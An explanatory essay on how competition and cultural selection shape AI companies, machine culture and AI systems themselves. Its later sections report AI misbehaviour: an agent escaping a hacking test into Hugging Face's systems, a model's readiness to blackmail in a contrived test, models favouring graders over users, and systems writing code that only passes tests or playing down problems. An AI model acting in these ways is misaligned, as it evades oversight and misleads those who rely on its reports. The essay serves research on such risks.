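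Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts to measure their effect. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes a test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%, so the cuts put Moonshot behind a direct competitor it would otherwise have beaten on this test.

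The cuts do not seem to have done much harm to the model's other abilities. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the model 65.7% on a test of general coding, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot probably lost little business, because few customers choose a model for its ability to write working attacks. A pause would be much harder for a company to survive, since it would hold back everything the company sells.

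The limit is also loose. Kimi K3, the previous model, solved only 33.3% of the tasks. Moonshot justifies the new model's 81% by saying the model still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. As closed models improve, Moonshot can release more dangerous models without breaking its own rule.

Governments may have influenced the decision as much as Moonshot's principles did. British and American officials had examined Kimi K3 that summer (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. A week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. That proposal is unlikely to have caused the decision, because the company had to filter the data before it trained the model, though it may have known the proposal was coming.

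### Twelve companies are a small population

Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, or 12 including Anthropic. Suppose half of the 12 promise to pause under some conditions, and each company then copies one picked at random. Chance alone would typically change the share of companies making the promise by 14 percentage points. One chief executive changing their mind would change it by 8. If companies without the promise grew 5% faster each year, they would take about seven years to gain 8 percentage points of market share.

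Three decisions by three companies therefore can't establish that selection is at work, though they fit a pattern it would produce. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up the commitments that would have required the most capital or time and kept less demanding ones. But a competent strategist would have predicted the same thing, which is Bagg's complaint about Darwinian social science.

The theory would be more useful if it could predict what happens to the industry as a whole. Researchers could list every commitment the 12 companies have made, estimate what each would cost to keep, and check five years later which ones remain. If the costly ones had disappeared even at companies whose leaders believed in them, or if those companies had shrunk, competition would be the better explanation. Leaders' choices would be the better explanation if the survival of commitments depended mostly on who ran the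 company.

### How safety rules reach the law

Although Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the idea of publishing a safety framework has spread widely. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act now require the leading developers to publish them. Legislators also copy one another. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it built on California's law.

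Karnofsky thinks governments find it much easier to require safety practices that companies already follow, because officials care a great deal about whether a practice would slow the industry down. He wrote in February 2026 that no regulation had come close to demanding specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Competition may therefore shape the law indirectly, because companies find out which practices they can adopt and still compete, and legislators mostly choose from those.

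Governments can also weaken or delay a rule after passing it. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

Fear of losing AI investment to other countries could explain the delay. Anthropic observed in February that AI policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. But the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were also late, which would have been a reason to wait even without foreign competition. The amendment also added a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of people, so it did not only loosen the rules. If the duties take effect on the new dates, late standards will look like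 the main reason for the delay, whereas a second postponement after the standards are ready would point to competition.

### A comforting belief about being replaced

Some people think that AI replacing humanity would be good or heroic, or that it is inevitable. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) calls these views successionism and argues that cultural evolution will favour them whether or not they are true.

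His argument starts from the discomfort of people who build advanced AI. Most of them have heard that it might escape human control, yet they work to speed it up and want to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is a sad prospect and extinction a dreadful one, and both clash with a long experience of technology making life better. People who feel these tensions will welcome a story that resolves them, especially one in which the future is good and those who build AI are its heroes.

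Such a story can be built from ideas people already express, such as that human beings are cruel and irrational, that caring only about one's own kind is bigotry, and that progress can't be stopped. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". Kulveit expects people to keep recombining these ideas until some combination catches on. He grants that other stories relieve the same discomfort and are more common, such as that the risk is small or that it is better for the good guys to build powerful AI first.

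That last story resembles Anthropic's reasoning, since its policy warns that responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research. But none of the three companies justified its decision by saying that AI should replace people. If comforting beliefs are affecting how companies build AI, the more modest ones probably matter more now.

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false, and some people may have reached successionism by thinking carefully about consciousness and value. Kulveit considers the view false and dangerous, but he keeps his reasons separate from his account of its spread. Among other things, he argues that humanity is far from reaching its potential, that replacement might be irreversible, and that most people want their children to inherit the future.

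He also argues that successionism doesn't help anyone predict events, make things or cooperate, so its usefulness can't explain why it spreads. He thinks ethics is so hard that clever people can find arguments for almost any position, and that they often choose one that suits what they already believe. He adds that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. This makes his explanation more plausible, but the difficulty of ethics is also a reason to doubt his own view.

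The same analysis applies to people who fear AI. The economist Tyler Cowen suggests that belief in AI risk appeals to people partly because they feel they have a secret insight on which a great deal depends. Believers can also see themselves as heroes, and they find friends and jobs among people who agree. Kulveit accepts that belief in AI risk is a strange case too. Relief from discomfort explains it less well, since the belief causes much of the discomfort.

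Explaining a belief by its emotional appeal can be a reason to give less weight to how many people hold it. If 30% of AI researchers would accept successionism because it comforts them, whether or not it were true, then learning that 30% accept it is no evidence for it. The explanation doesn't affect whether their arguments for it are sound.

Kulveit's account is also testable. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to the development of advanced AI. To test this, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they started work at AI companies, because a higher share of successionists inside the companies than outside could be because people who already liked the idea were keener to join. Researchers could also give readers versions of a successionist essay with and without the flattering role for AI developers, and count how often each group passed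 it on.

### Companies that could be copied whole

Selection among companies has so far had little chance to accumulate improvements because, as Yudkowsky argued, a company's descendants hardly resemble it. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, argues that this would change if AI did all the work. A company could copy its best engineer a million times, including the judgement and know-how that people take years to acquire. It could also copy a team that works well together and assign it to a thousand projects, or copy its chief executive so that the same mind reviewed every product and answered every customer. Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

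Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why one superb company has not cloned itself and driven all the others out of business. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people. Patel expects automated companies to evolve far faster because they would not have this limitation.

Companies of AI workers could copy themselves far more accurately than human companies do. If each new company founded by former employees keeps half of what made the old one good, about 6% is left after four generations. If a company of AI workers passed on 99.9% each time, half would still be left after nearly 700 generations. Improvements could then build on one another.

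Patel says he is only about 25% sure that automated firms would work roughly like this. His argument assumes that AI can do practically anything a human worker can, that there is enough computing power to run all the copies, and that a company's success comes from things that can be copied. Patel recognises that data and intellectual property would become more valuable once anyone could duplicate skilled workers, and their owners could refuse to share them. A good location, loyal customers or a government licence might be impossible to copy.

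Even if companies can be copied accurately, the wrong ones may be copied. Alchian's coin-tossing example shows how easily luck can produce a long record of success, and perfect copies of a company that was only lucky would do no better than average. Selection also requires differences between the copies, so somebody would have to vary them on purpose or let them learn different things.

There might not even be a population of companies to select from. A company that can copy its workers cheaply has less reason to buy from others, and Patel considers whether the first company to automate everything might take over the economy. He doubts it, because a very large company needs outside competition to learn when its plans are failing. Market profits and losses would still provide that test, although shareholders would struggle to supervise managers who knew vastly more than they did. He suggests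 that departments inside the company might compete in much the same way, with successful ones receiving more money and computing power.

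## What changes when machines produce, pass on and choose ideas?

Companies that can copy themselves whole are still hypothetical, but machines already take part in human culture. They write songs and essays, answer questions, and rank what appears on people's screens. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use the title term for culture that machines generate or mediate. They argue that machines now affect all three steps of cultural evolution by producing new variants, passing variants on, and influencing which ones people keep.

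Earlier upheavals mostly began with a change in one of three steps: producing ideas, passing them on or choosing among them. Chinese gunpowder gave Europeans a new way to fight, the printing press changed how ideas spread, and the Renaissance taste for classical ideas changed which ideas people preferred. If machines are changing all three steps at once, culture could change unusually fast.

### A third replicator or a new printing press?

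Blackmore had already made a bolder claim in a 2008 lecture, listed on her web page *Tremes*. In *Temes* (2010), she argued that a third replicator, after genes and memes, was emerging, made of digital information that machines copy, vary and select. Her examples were programs that recombined old texts and search engines that chose which pages to show. Replying to an enthusiastic reader, she pointed out that people still did the wanting and choosing, and said the crucial step would come when artificial systems searched for purposes of their own. *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), on the blog Evolving Thoughts, dismissed an earlier version of the idea as handwaving.

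One old objection to memes is that people reconstruct ideas instead of copying them, as when they retell a story. Digital files avoid this objection because computers copy them almost perfectly. But language models usually rewrite a text instead of duplicating it, so the debate over whether ideas are really copied applies to them too.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A price sums up the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers, none of whom needs to understand the whole economy. Similarly, a job applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on letters by thousands of earlier applicants. On this view, large models are not agents, because they don't revise their picture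 of a changing world or set new goals. Farrell and his colleagues also think that making the models bigger would not change this.

The comparison with print has held up better than the claim about agents. Companies now use groups of language models for negotiation and planning, as *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) notes. James Evans, one of Farrell's co-authors, has since co-written *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026), which combines the two views. It still denies that AI systems are best understood as humanlike minds, but it describes the same model as both an instrument for reading a culture and "a new actor rewriting it".

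Machines matter to cultural evolution if they change which ideas people end up with, whether or not the machines have agency. A printing press has no goals, yet it changed which ideas spread.

### New moves in an old game

The clearest case of a machine adding something new to human culture comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four of their five games. In the second game it played move 37, which it estimated a human would play with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, by playing itself 4.9 million times in three days. It found strategies people already knew, as well as better ones.

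Professional Go players hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but the quality of their decisions rose sharply soon afterwards. A program based on AlphaGo Zero graded those decisions, so the measure partly rewards playing like the program, though the program also plays better than any human. Brinkmann and colleagues add that, besides imitating AlphaGo, players began to make moves that differed from both its play and earlier human play, so the machine's discoveries led people to make their own.

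Go is an unusually favourable case, because every game has a clear winner and a program can practise easily. Elsewhere, machines can produce vast numbers of new variants that hardly spread. Deezer, a music streaming service, has reported receiving tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. But Deezer keeps the tracks out of its recommendations, so its figures don't show whether listeners dislike AI music or seldom come across it.

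Machines could reduce cultural variety. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) reviews several experiments on this, though most used models that are now several generations old. In one from 2024, people who could use AI-generated ideas wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. In another, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with ideas that were more similar to one another's. A third found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

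Suggestions from an AI assistant can help individual writers while reducing the variety of plots the group produces. Suppose ten writers each pick one of 20 plots at random. On average, they will use about eight different plots. If five of them instead accept the same suggestion from an assistant, the group will use only about five. The suggested plot may well be better than the ones those five would have picked, but later writers will have fewer plots to build on.

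These experiments mostly covered single sessions, so they don't establish that AI has narrowed a whole culture. The Go players became more inventive after exposure to a machine that had found moves through its own search, while the writers used models that had mainly learned to reproduce human text. That difference may matter less now, because companies also train language models by trial and error.

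### A puzzle that punishes caution

People may admire a machine's discovery without keeping it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,155 people recruited online. Each player made ten moves through a network whose links were worth between −50 and +400 points. A player who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten gains of 200, but one who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach the links worth 400 and earn up to 2,650.

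The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations were all human. In the other half, three players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were human. The machines were small neural networks that had learned by trial and error, practising on 1,000 puzzles in five minutes, the same time that people had for six puzzles.

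From the second generation on, each player went through these steps:

1. The player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Players knew that some of these might be machines, but not which ones.
2. The player watched the chosen player's moves on a puzzle, repeated them, and then tried to solve the same puzzle alone. This happened with four puzzles.
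3. The player solved four new puzzles, and the next generation could learn from these solutions.

No player met the same puzzle twice, apart from the repeats during learning, so memorising a sequence of moves was no use.

In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, 90% of the first learners chose a machine to learn from. In 9 of these 15 populations, the strategy survived in every later generation, after the machines had gone. Players in the final generation still scored about 229 points more than their counterparts in all-human populations. Many players understood what they were copying, since between 30% and 50% in each generation could explain in writing that accepting losses led to higher scores.

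All 15 mixed populations had the strategy in the second generation, but six lost it over the next three. At that rate, half of the remaining populations would lose it about every four generations. Random drift should cause fewer such losses in larger populations. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations could trace a line of teachers back to a machine, including players who no longer used its strategy, so descent from a machine is not enough to show that people inherited its ideas.

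The researchers designed the puzzle to be hard for people to solve, easy to learn from someone else, and easy to score. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies without help and failed to learn more complicated ones. In simulations of populations of 20 over 20 generations, machine discoveries failed to last when they were hard to pass on or when luck made it difficult to tell who was performing well. Business strategies often have both problems, as Alchian's coin-tossers illustrate. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but much weaker evidence of how often they will.

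### A hundred retellings

Language models also pass text to one another, for instance when one summarises a report that another wrote. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied what happens to a text over 100 such steps. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI. A fresh copy of the model then received only that message and the same instruction. They ran the chain 100 times.

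The researchers tracked 26 facts and details in the story. On average, 8.8 of them survived, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but the 6–3 council vote survived in only 30% of them. Quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within a few steps. By the end, the story was about 50 words long.

The instruction to share only the important parts encouraged some of this shortening, but it doesn't explain as well why the tone of other texts changed. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten passages that made the same claims about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 to 10, the passages began 4.81 points apart and ended 0.60 apart, at around 4.4. The cautious passages had become more confident and the most confident ones less so, which makes this moderate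 tone a cultural attractor for the model.

Even a very weak pull can produce this effect. If each retelling closed 2% of the remaining distance to the attractor, 100 retellings would close 87% of the original distance. Mathematical models of learning predict a similar drift. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) explains that when each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the chain moves towards what learners already expect and away from the original evidence. But a language model doesn't always settle on one version. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), some texts that a model rephrased repeatedly kept changing, while others began to alternate between a few versions.

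People who read texts from the end of the chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts. Real chains are likely to be shorter than 100 steps and to mix different models, whose tendencies might partly cancel out. But expressions of doubt disappeared so early that even a short chain could make a tentative finding look firm.

### Groups of models that agree on a word

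Models can also settle on shared conventions. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this with a game in which two models from a group each choose one of two words. Both gain points if they choose the same word and lose points if they don't. Each model remembers its last few games but isn't told to seek agreement across the group. Even so, nearly all the groups ended up using a single word.

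A group's choice could differ from what its members preferred at the start. Four models had almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two. The choice could also depend on group size. When groups based on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. Testing each model separately would not have revealed these results. Most of the models dated from 2024, and the researchers mainly simulated the groups from each model's measured probabilities, so the particular words chosen are weak evidence about current systems.

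The players in this game are rewarded for matching. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that such rewards are already known to produce conventions, so the game shows that models can sustain a norm when rewarded for it, but not which norms they would form by themselves. It adds that a true convention could have been different, as with driving on the left or the right. Random drift could decide which word won in small groups, but in large groups the same word always won because of the model's own tendencies.

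According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small groups of models that stick to a new convention can get the other models to abandon the old one.

### From chatbots to podcasts

The best evidence that people have picked up something from language models concerns vocabulary. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that "underscores" appeared in 0.8% of scientific articles from one large publisher in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025. But a model may have written or edited many of those articles, so the increase doesn't prove that scientists themselves use the word more.

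Speech is better evidence. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) examined more than a million hours of speech and found that words ChatGPT favours became more common in spontaneous speech after its release in November 2022. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists "delve" and "meticulous" among these words and reports that the rise was attributed to ChatGPT by comparing how common the words became with an estimate of how common they would otherwise have been. In a later experiment, Yakura's team found that people adopt a chatbot's words after talking to it briefly. This makes it more likely that ChatGPT caused the wider change, although many speakers probably learned the words from other people.

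The effect extends beyond English and science. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words AI overuses have become more common in news writing, while comparable words have not. As with scientific articles, AI may have produced some of that writing.

The change in vocabulary may still be small. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers and found that language models had affected slightly more than 1,000 words out of tens of millions. Computer science had changed most and mathematics hardly at all. But this proportion understates the effect, because most of those tens of millions of words must be extremely rare. A better measure would be how often readers meet the affected words.

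People can also change which words they use without changing what those words mean. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that studies of this kind measure who or what produces text, "not yet what words mean". To detect a change in meaning, researchers would have to show that people now use a word such as "fairness" for different things than before, and that they learned to do so from machines.

### Who decides what people see

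Recommender systems, which choose the posts, songs and products to show each person, have influenced selection for longer than chatbots have. Suppose one in ten people who hear either of two songs adds it to a playlist. If a streaming service plays the first song to 600 people and the second to 400, 60 people add the first and 40 add the second, although people like the songs equally.

Some recommender systems favour whatever is already popular. This works like a conformist copying rule, except that a company sets its strength. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research showing that the "who to follow" feature of X, formerly Twitter, disproportionately benefited the most popular users. Other systems recommend what similar users liked, which can help people find little-known songs they like. Companies usually design these systems to hold people's attention, so angry or frightening posts may spread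 further than users want.

Recommendation systems certainly influence what people encounter, but how they change what people believe or value is much less certain. Users respond to recommendations, the system learns from their responses, and creators make more of whatever it promotes. A rise in angry posts could therefore start with the users, the system or the creators.

AI summaries also select ideas by leaving some out. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this with texts that contained four arguments about a housing policy or a controversial speaker at a university. After 100 retellings, the stronger arguments kept 25% of their content and the weaker ones 14%. The environmental case for building more homes kept 34% of its content when it was retold alone, but only 14% when it was retold with the other arguments. Arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally well overall, so the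 model seemed to favour stronger arguments rather than a political side.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because models may just keep the arguments that models consider strong. The researchers based their choice of strong and weak arguments partly on earlier research with people, but they checked it with a language model. This kind of summary might remove valid arguments that few people have thought of, and those would be especially useful in a debate.

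### When output becomes input

Models learn from published text, and people publish text that models have written. Several steps connect one model's output to the next model's training:

1. A model generates text, which reflects both its training data and the preferences of the people who rated its answers during training.
2. People decide what to publish, often after editing it, and others copy or quote it.
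3. Developers collect text from the web and filter it.
4. A new model learns from what remains, and its output goes through the same steps.

People's choices can matter at every step. For instance, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes evidence that models overuse words such as "delve" because they were trained on human ratings. If so, the preferences of a few thousand raters may have influenced how podcasters speak.

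The loop can also remove rare material without anyone choosing to. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) trained small models on *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*, and trained each new model on the previous one's output. Rare words disappeared almost exactly as fast as expected from random drift. If a new text is as long as the old one and each of its words is a random draw from the old one, a word that occurred k times has a probability of about e<sup>−k</sup> of disappearing. A word that occurred once therefore has a 37% chance of disappearing in one round, while a word that occurred ten times has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

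A larger model lost more at the first copy and less afterwards. Researchers call severe losses of this kind model collapse. It happens mainly when machine text replaces human text, so developers can prevent it. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a 2024 finding that models avoid collapse when machine text accumulates alongside the original human data.

### Sydney and the glue on the pizza

Two famous episodes show parts of this loop outside the laboratory. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes used the name Sydney, produced messages declaring love for Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, and urging him to leave his wife. The newspaper published the transcript, and the story spread around the world. Roose later wrote that other companies' chatbots generated hostile descriptions of him, and he suspected that they had learned this from the articles about Sydney.

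The original conversation is well documented, but there isn't good evidence that it influenced later models. A chatbot that is hostile towards Roose may have found the articles through a web search, or the user's question may have suggested the hostility. A proper test would train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the Sydney articles, then compare their answers about Roose. Whether a persona could spread because of what it leads people to publish is a separate question about selection among AI systems.

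The second episode is a smaller loop, but there is better evidence that it was complete. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers shown above search results, suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit. A *Business Insider* journalist then made such a pizza, ate some and wrote about it. In June *The Verge* reported that Google's answer to a question about how much glue to put on pizza now cited her article.

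Reporters published screenshots and could check the source that Google cited, so every step can be traced. But the second answer came from searching the web, not from training a new model on the article. That made the loop faster, taking only weeks, and easier to break, because a search company can change its results without retraining a model. The episode also shows that a story about bad advice can spread widely even when almost nobody follows the advice.

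### Which of the three steps has changed?

The clearest evidence of change is in how ideas are passed on. Go players learned from AlphaGo, players of the network puzzle kept a machine's strategy after the machines had gone, and people began to say words that ChatGPT favours. Each finding rests on a comparison with what people did before the machine or without it. But these changes are narrow, and none of them shows that machines have altered people's values or institutions.

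The volume of variation has certainly increased, but Go is still the clearest case of machines giving people ideas that they then developed further. Machines also clearly select what people see, but it is hard to show that this has changed which ideas last. Platforms could test this by ranking posts differently for randomly chosen communities and checking years later which ideas people there still held. The communities would have to be fairly separate, or ideas that spread in one would soon reach the others.

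## Will selection act on AI systems themselves?

People choose among AI systems as well as among the ideas those systems produce. Developers build on some models and drop others, customers keep paying for some, and users share the prompts they like. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that these choices will amount to natural selection and favour AI systems that spread at people's expense.

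### Why selection might produce selfish machines

The argument of Dan Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, has seven steps:

1. AI systems will vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs and imitate their rivals.
3. Some systems will spread more than others, because they are more useful or merely seem so.
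4. These are Lewontin's three conditions, so selection will act on AI.
5. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers are then readier to mate.
6. Kinship and returned favours make altruism pay among animals and people, but they will not protect people from AI systems that no longer need them.
7. Competition between companies and between states will push people to give up the control that could have prevented this.

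A design can spread without reproducing, as Chrome's did. Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome, so a rival product now contains much of Chrome's design.

Selection might favour bad behaviour. Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. Suppose this earns it 1% more in each round, and companies deploy agents in proportion to what they earn. The agents told not to get caught would grow from 1% of the population to half in 462 rounds. That is over 38 years if a round lasts a month, but far less if rounds are short, as with Bostrom's copied minds. Hendrycks thinks several AI generations could fit into a few minutes.

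Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build cleverer but less intelligible successors would count, and Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over someone's job often does too. Selection for selfish AI in this sense is quite likely, because customers pay for automation. The claim that selection will favor AI that deceives people or resists being switched off needs separate evidence.

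### Dogs, not wolves

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dogs do too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Lions are selfish because no breeder chooses which of them reproduce. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to argue that AI will undergo it, and then a narrow one, selection without a breeder, to predict the result.

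A population can be called domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI is domesticated by this definition, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Competition between companies need not make products more dangerous either. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and its makers understand it less well. They answer that breeders bred plants and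 animals successfully for centuries without understanding genes.

The comparison with airlines works only for dangers that customers or regulators can see. Plane crashes are widely reported, but someone who gets flattering advice from a chatbot may just give it a good rating. This is an example of what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which breeders change a breed just by keeping the animals they like, as opposed to methodical selection, in which they aim at a result. People liked pugs with flat faces, and by choosing them they produced dogs that struggle to breathe, which nobody wanted. AI is probably subject to both kinds of selection, so it can acquire traits that nobody intended even while it stays under human control.

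### What would it take to go feral?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems escaped domestication and competed for many generations. Their argument implies four conditions for this to happen, and AI in 2026 meets some better than others.

To evolve free of human selection, AI systems would have to control their own copying. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a supposedly isolated test of hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026), OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual restrictions to see what its models could do. To reproduce, an escaped agent would also have to copy its own weights, find computers to run them on, and keep doing so while people tried to stop it. Models with published weights are partly outside human control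 because nobody can recall them. But people still decide which of these models to copy and alter, though no central body coordinates their choices.

Copies would also have to inherit differences that people hadn't chosen, and this already happens. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied what they call hereditary traits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a readiness to commit blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the old model's answers with another model's removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a model picked up a preference from its teacher even though other models, told what to look for, had filtered the teacher's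 answers.

Such traits can last for many generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) began with a model trained on text about owls, and each later model learned from numbers that its predecessor had generated. Owls appeared in none of 300 answers from the original model, but in 56% of the first generation's test answers and 21% of the tenth's. The trait lost about a tenth of its strength per generation on average. To keep such a trait level, selection would have to favour it by roughly 11% per generation.

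A third condition is that success must depend on something other than what people want. AI partly meets this condition, because training and customers both reward what looks good to people, even though it may not be good for them.

Finally, the unwanted traits would have to build up over many generations without anyone correcting them. Companies release a few models a year, so they have time to notice a problem and withdraw the model. But within a single training run, or among thousands of agents that copy one another, many more rounds of selection can pass before anyone checks.

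Even AI systems that copy themselves might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich think highly intelligent systems would more likely plan their own improvement. Darwinian theory would then be a poor guide to how the systems changed, but people wouldn't regain control of them.

### Four kinds of competition

Selection can act on AI at several levels, and a trait that does well at one may do badly at another.

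| What competes | What makes a version more common | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours inside a model | High scores in training | The developer |
| Whole models | Customers keep them and developers build on them | The developer, unless the weights are public |
| Prompts and personas | Users repost them | Users and websites |
| Agents at work | Operators run more copies | The operator |

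A model that flatters people may keep its customers but fail its developer's safety tests. A persona can spread among users even after the underlying model's developer decides to discourage it. Competition between AI companies affects selection at every level, because it influences what developers reward and how long they spend on checks.

### What training makes more common

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Suppose the model reasons about what the grader rewards in 1% of its attempts, and those attempts score 0.8 on average while the rest score 0.6. If training worked exactly like the replicator dynamics, this habit would appear in half of all attempts after 16 rounds. But the model also gets better at the tasks in the ordinary way. If the scores of ordinary attempts catch up before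 the habit has spread, the habit loses its advantage.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such effects. It quantifies the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, a purpose similar to that of Price's equation. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

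A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts and tries to work out what the grader rewards in 1% of them. If there is only one kind of task, it practises the ordinary skill 9,900 times and working out what the grader rewards 100 times. If the attempts are instead spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and ordinary skills don't carry over from one kind to another, each ordinary skill gets only 99 attempts. Working out what the grader rewards does carry over, so it still gets 100. If the model had started by doing this in only 0.1% of attempts, it would take about 1,000 kinds of task for it to get as much practice as each ordinary skill.

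*Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model, produced the same pattern in simulations, where the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it needed to win. The result assumes that thinking about reward raises scores on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also sorts every attempt into one of two types, which the post calls unrealistic. One reader pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over well too, so varied training should also favour general skills that everybody wants.

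The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more often with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. Olmo's less varied training might explain the difference, but this is an after-the-fact explanation. A better test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of tasks and keep everything else the same.

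Milder forms of the problem are common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely write code that passes only the tests they face, or play down problems in their work. It calls the underlying motivations "fitness-seeking" because they centre on doing well in training and evaluation. These motivations need not include a wish to survive or multiply. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking, so researchers who look only for an interest in reward could miss them.

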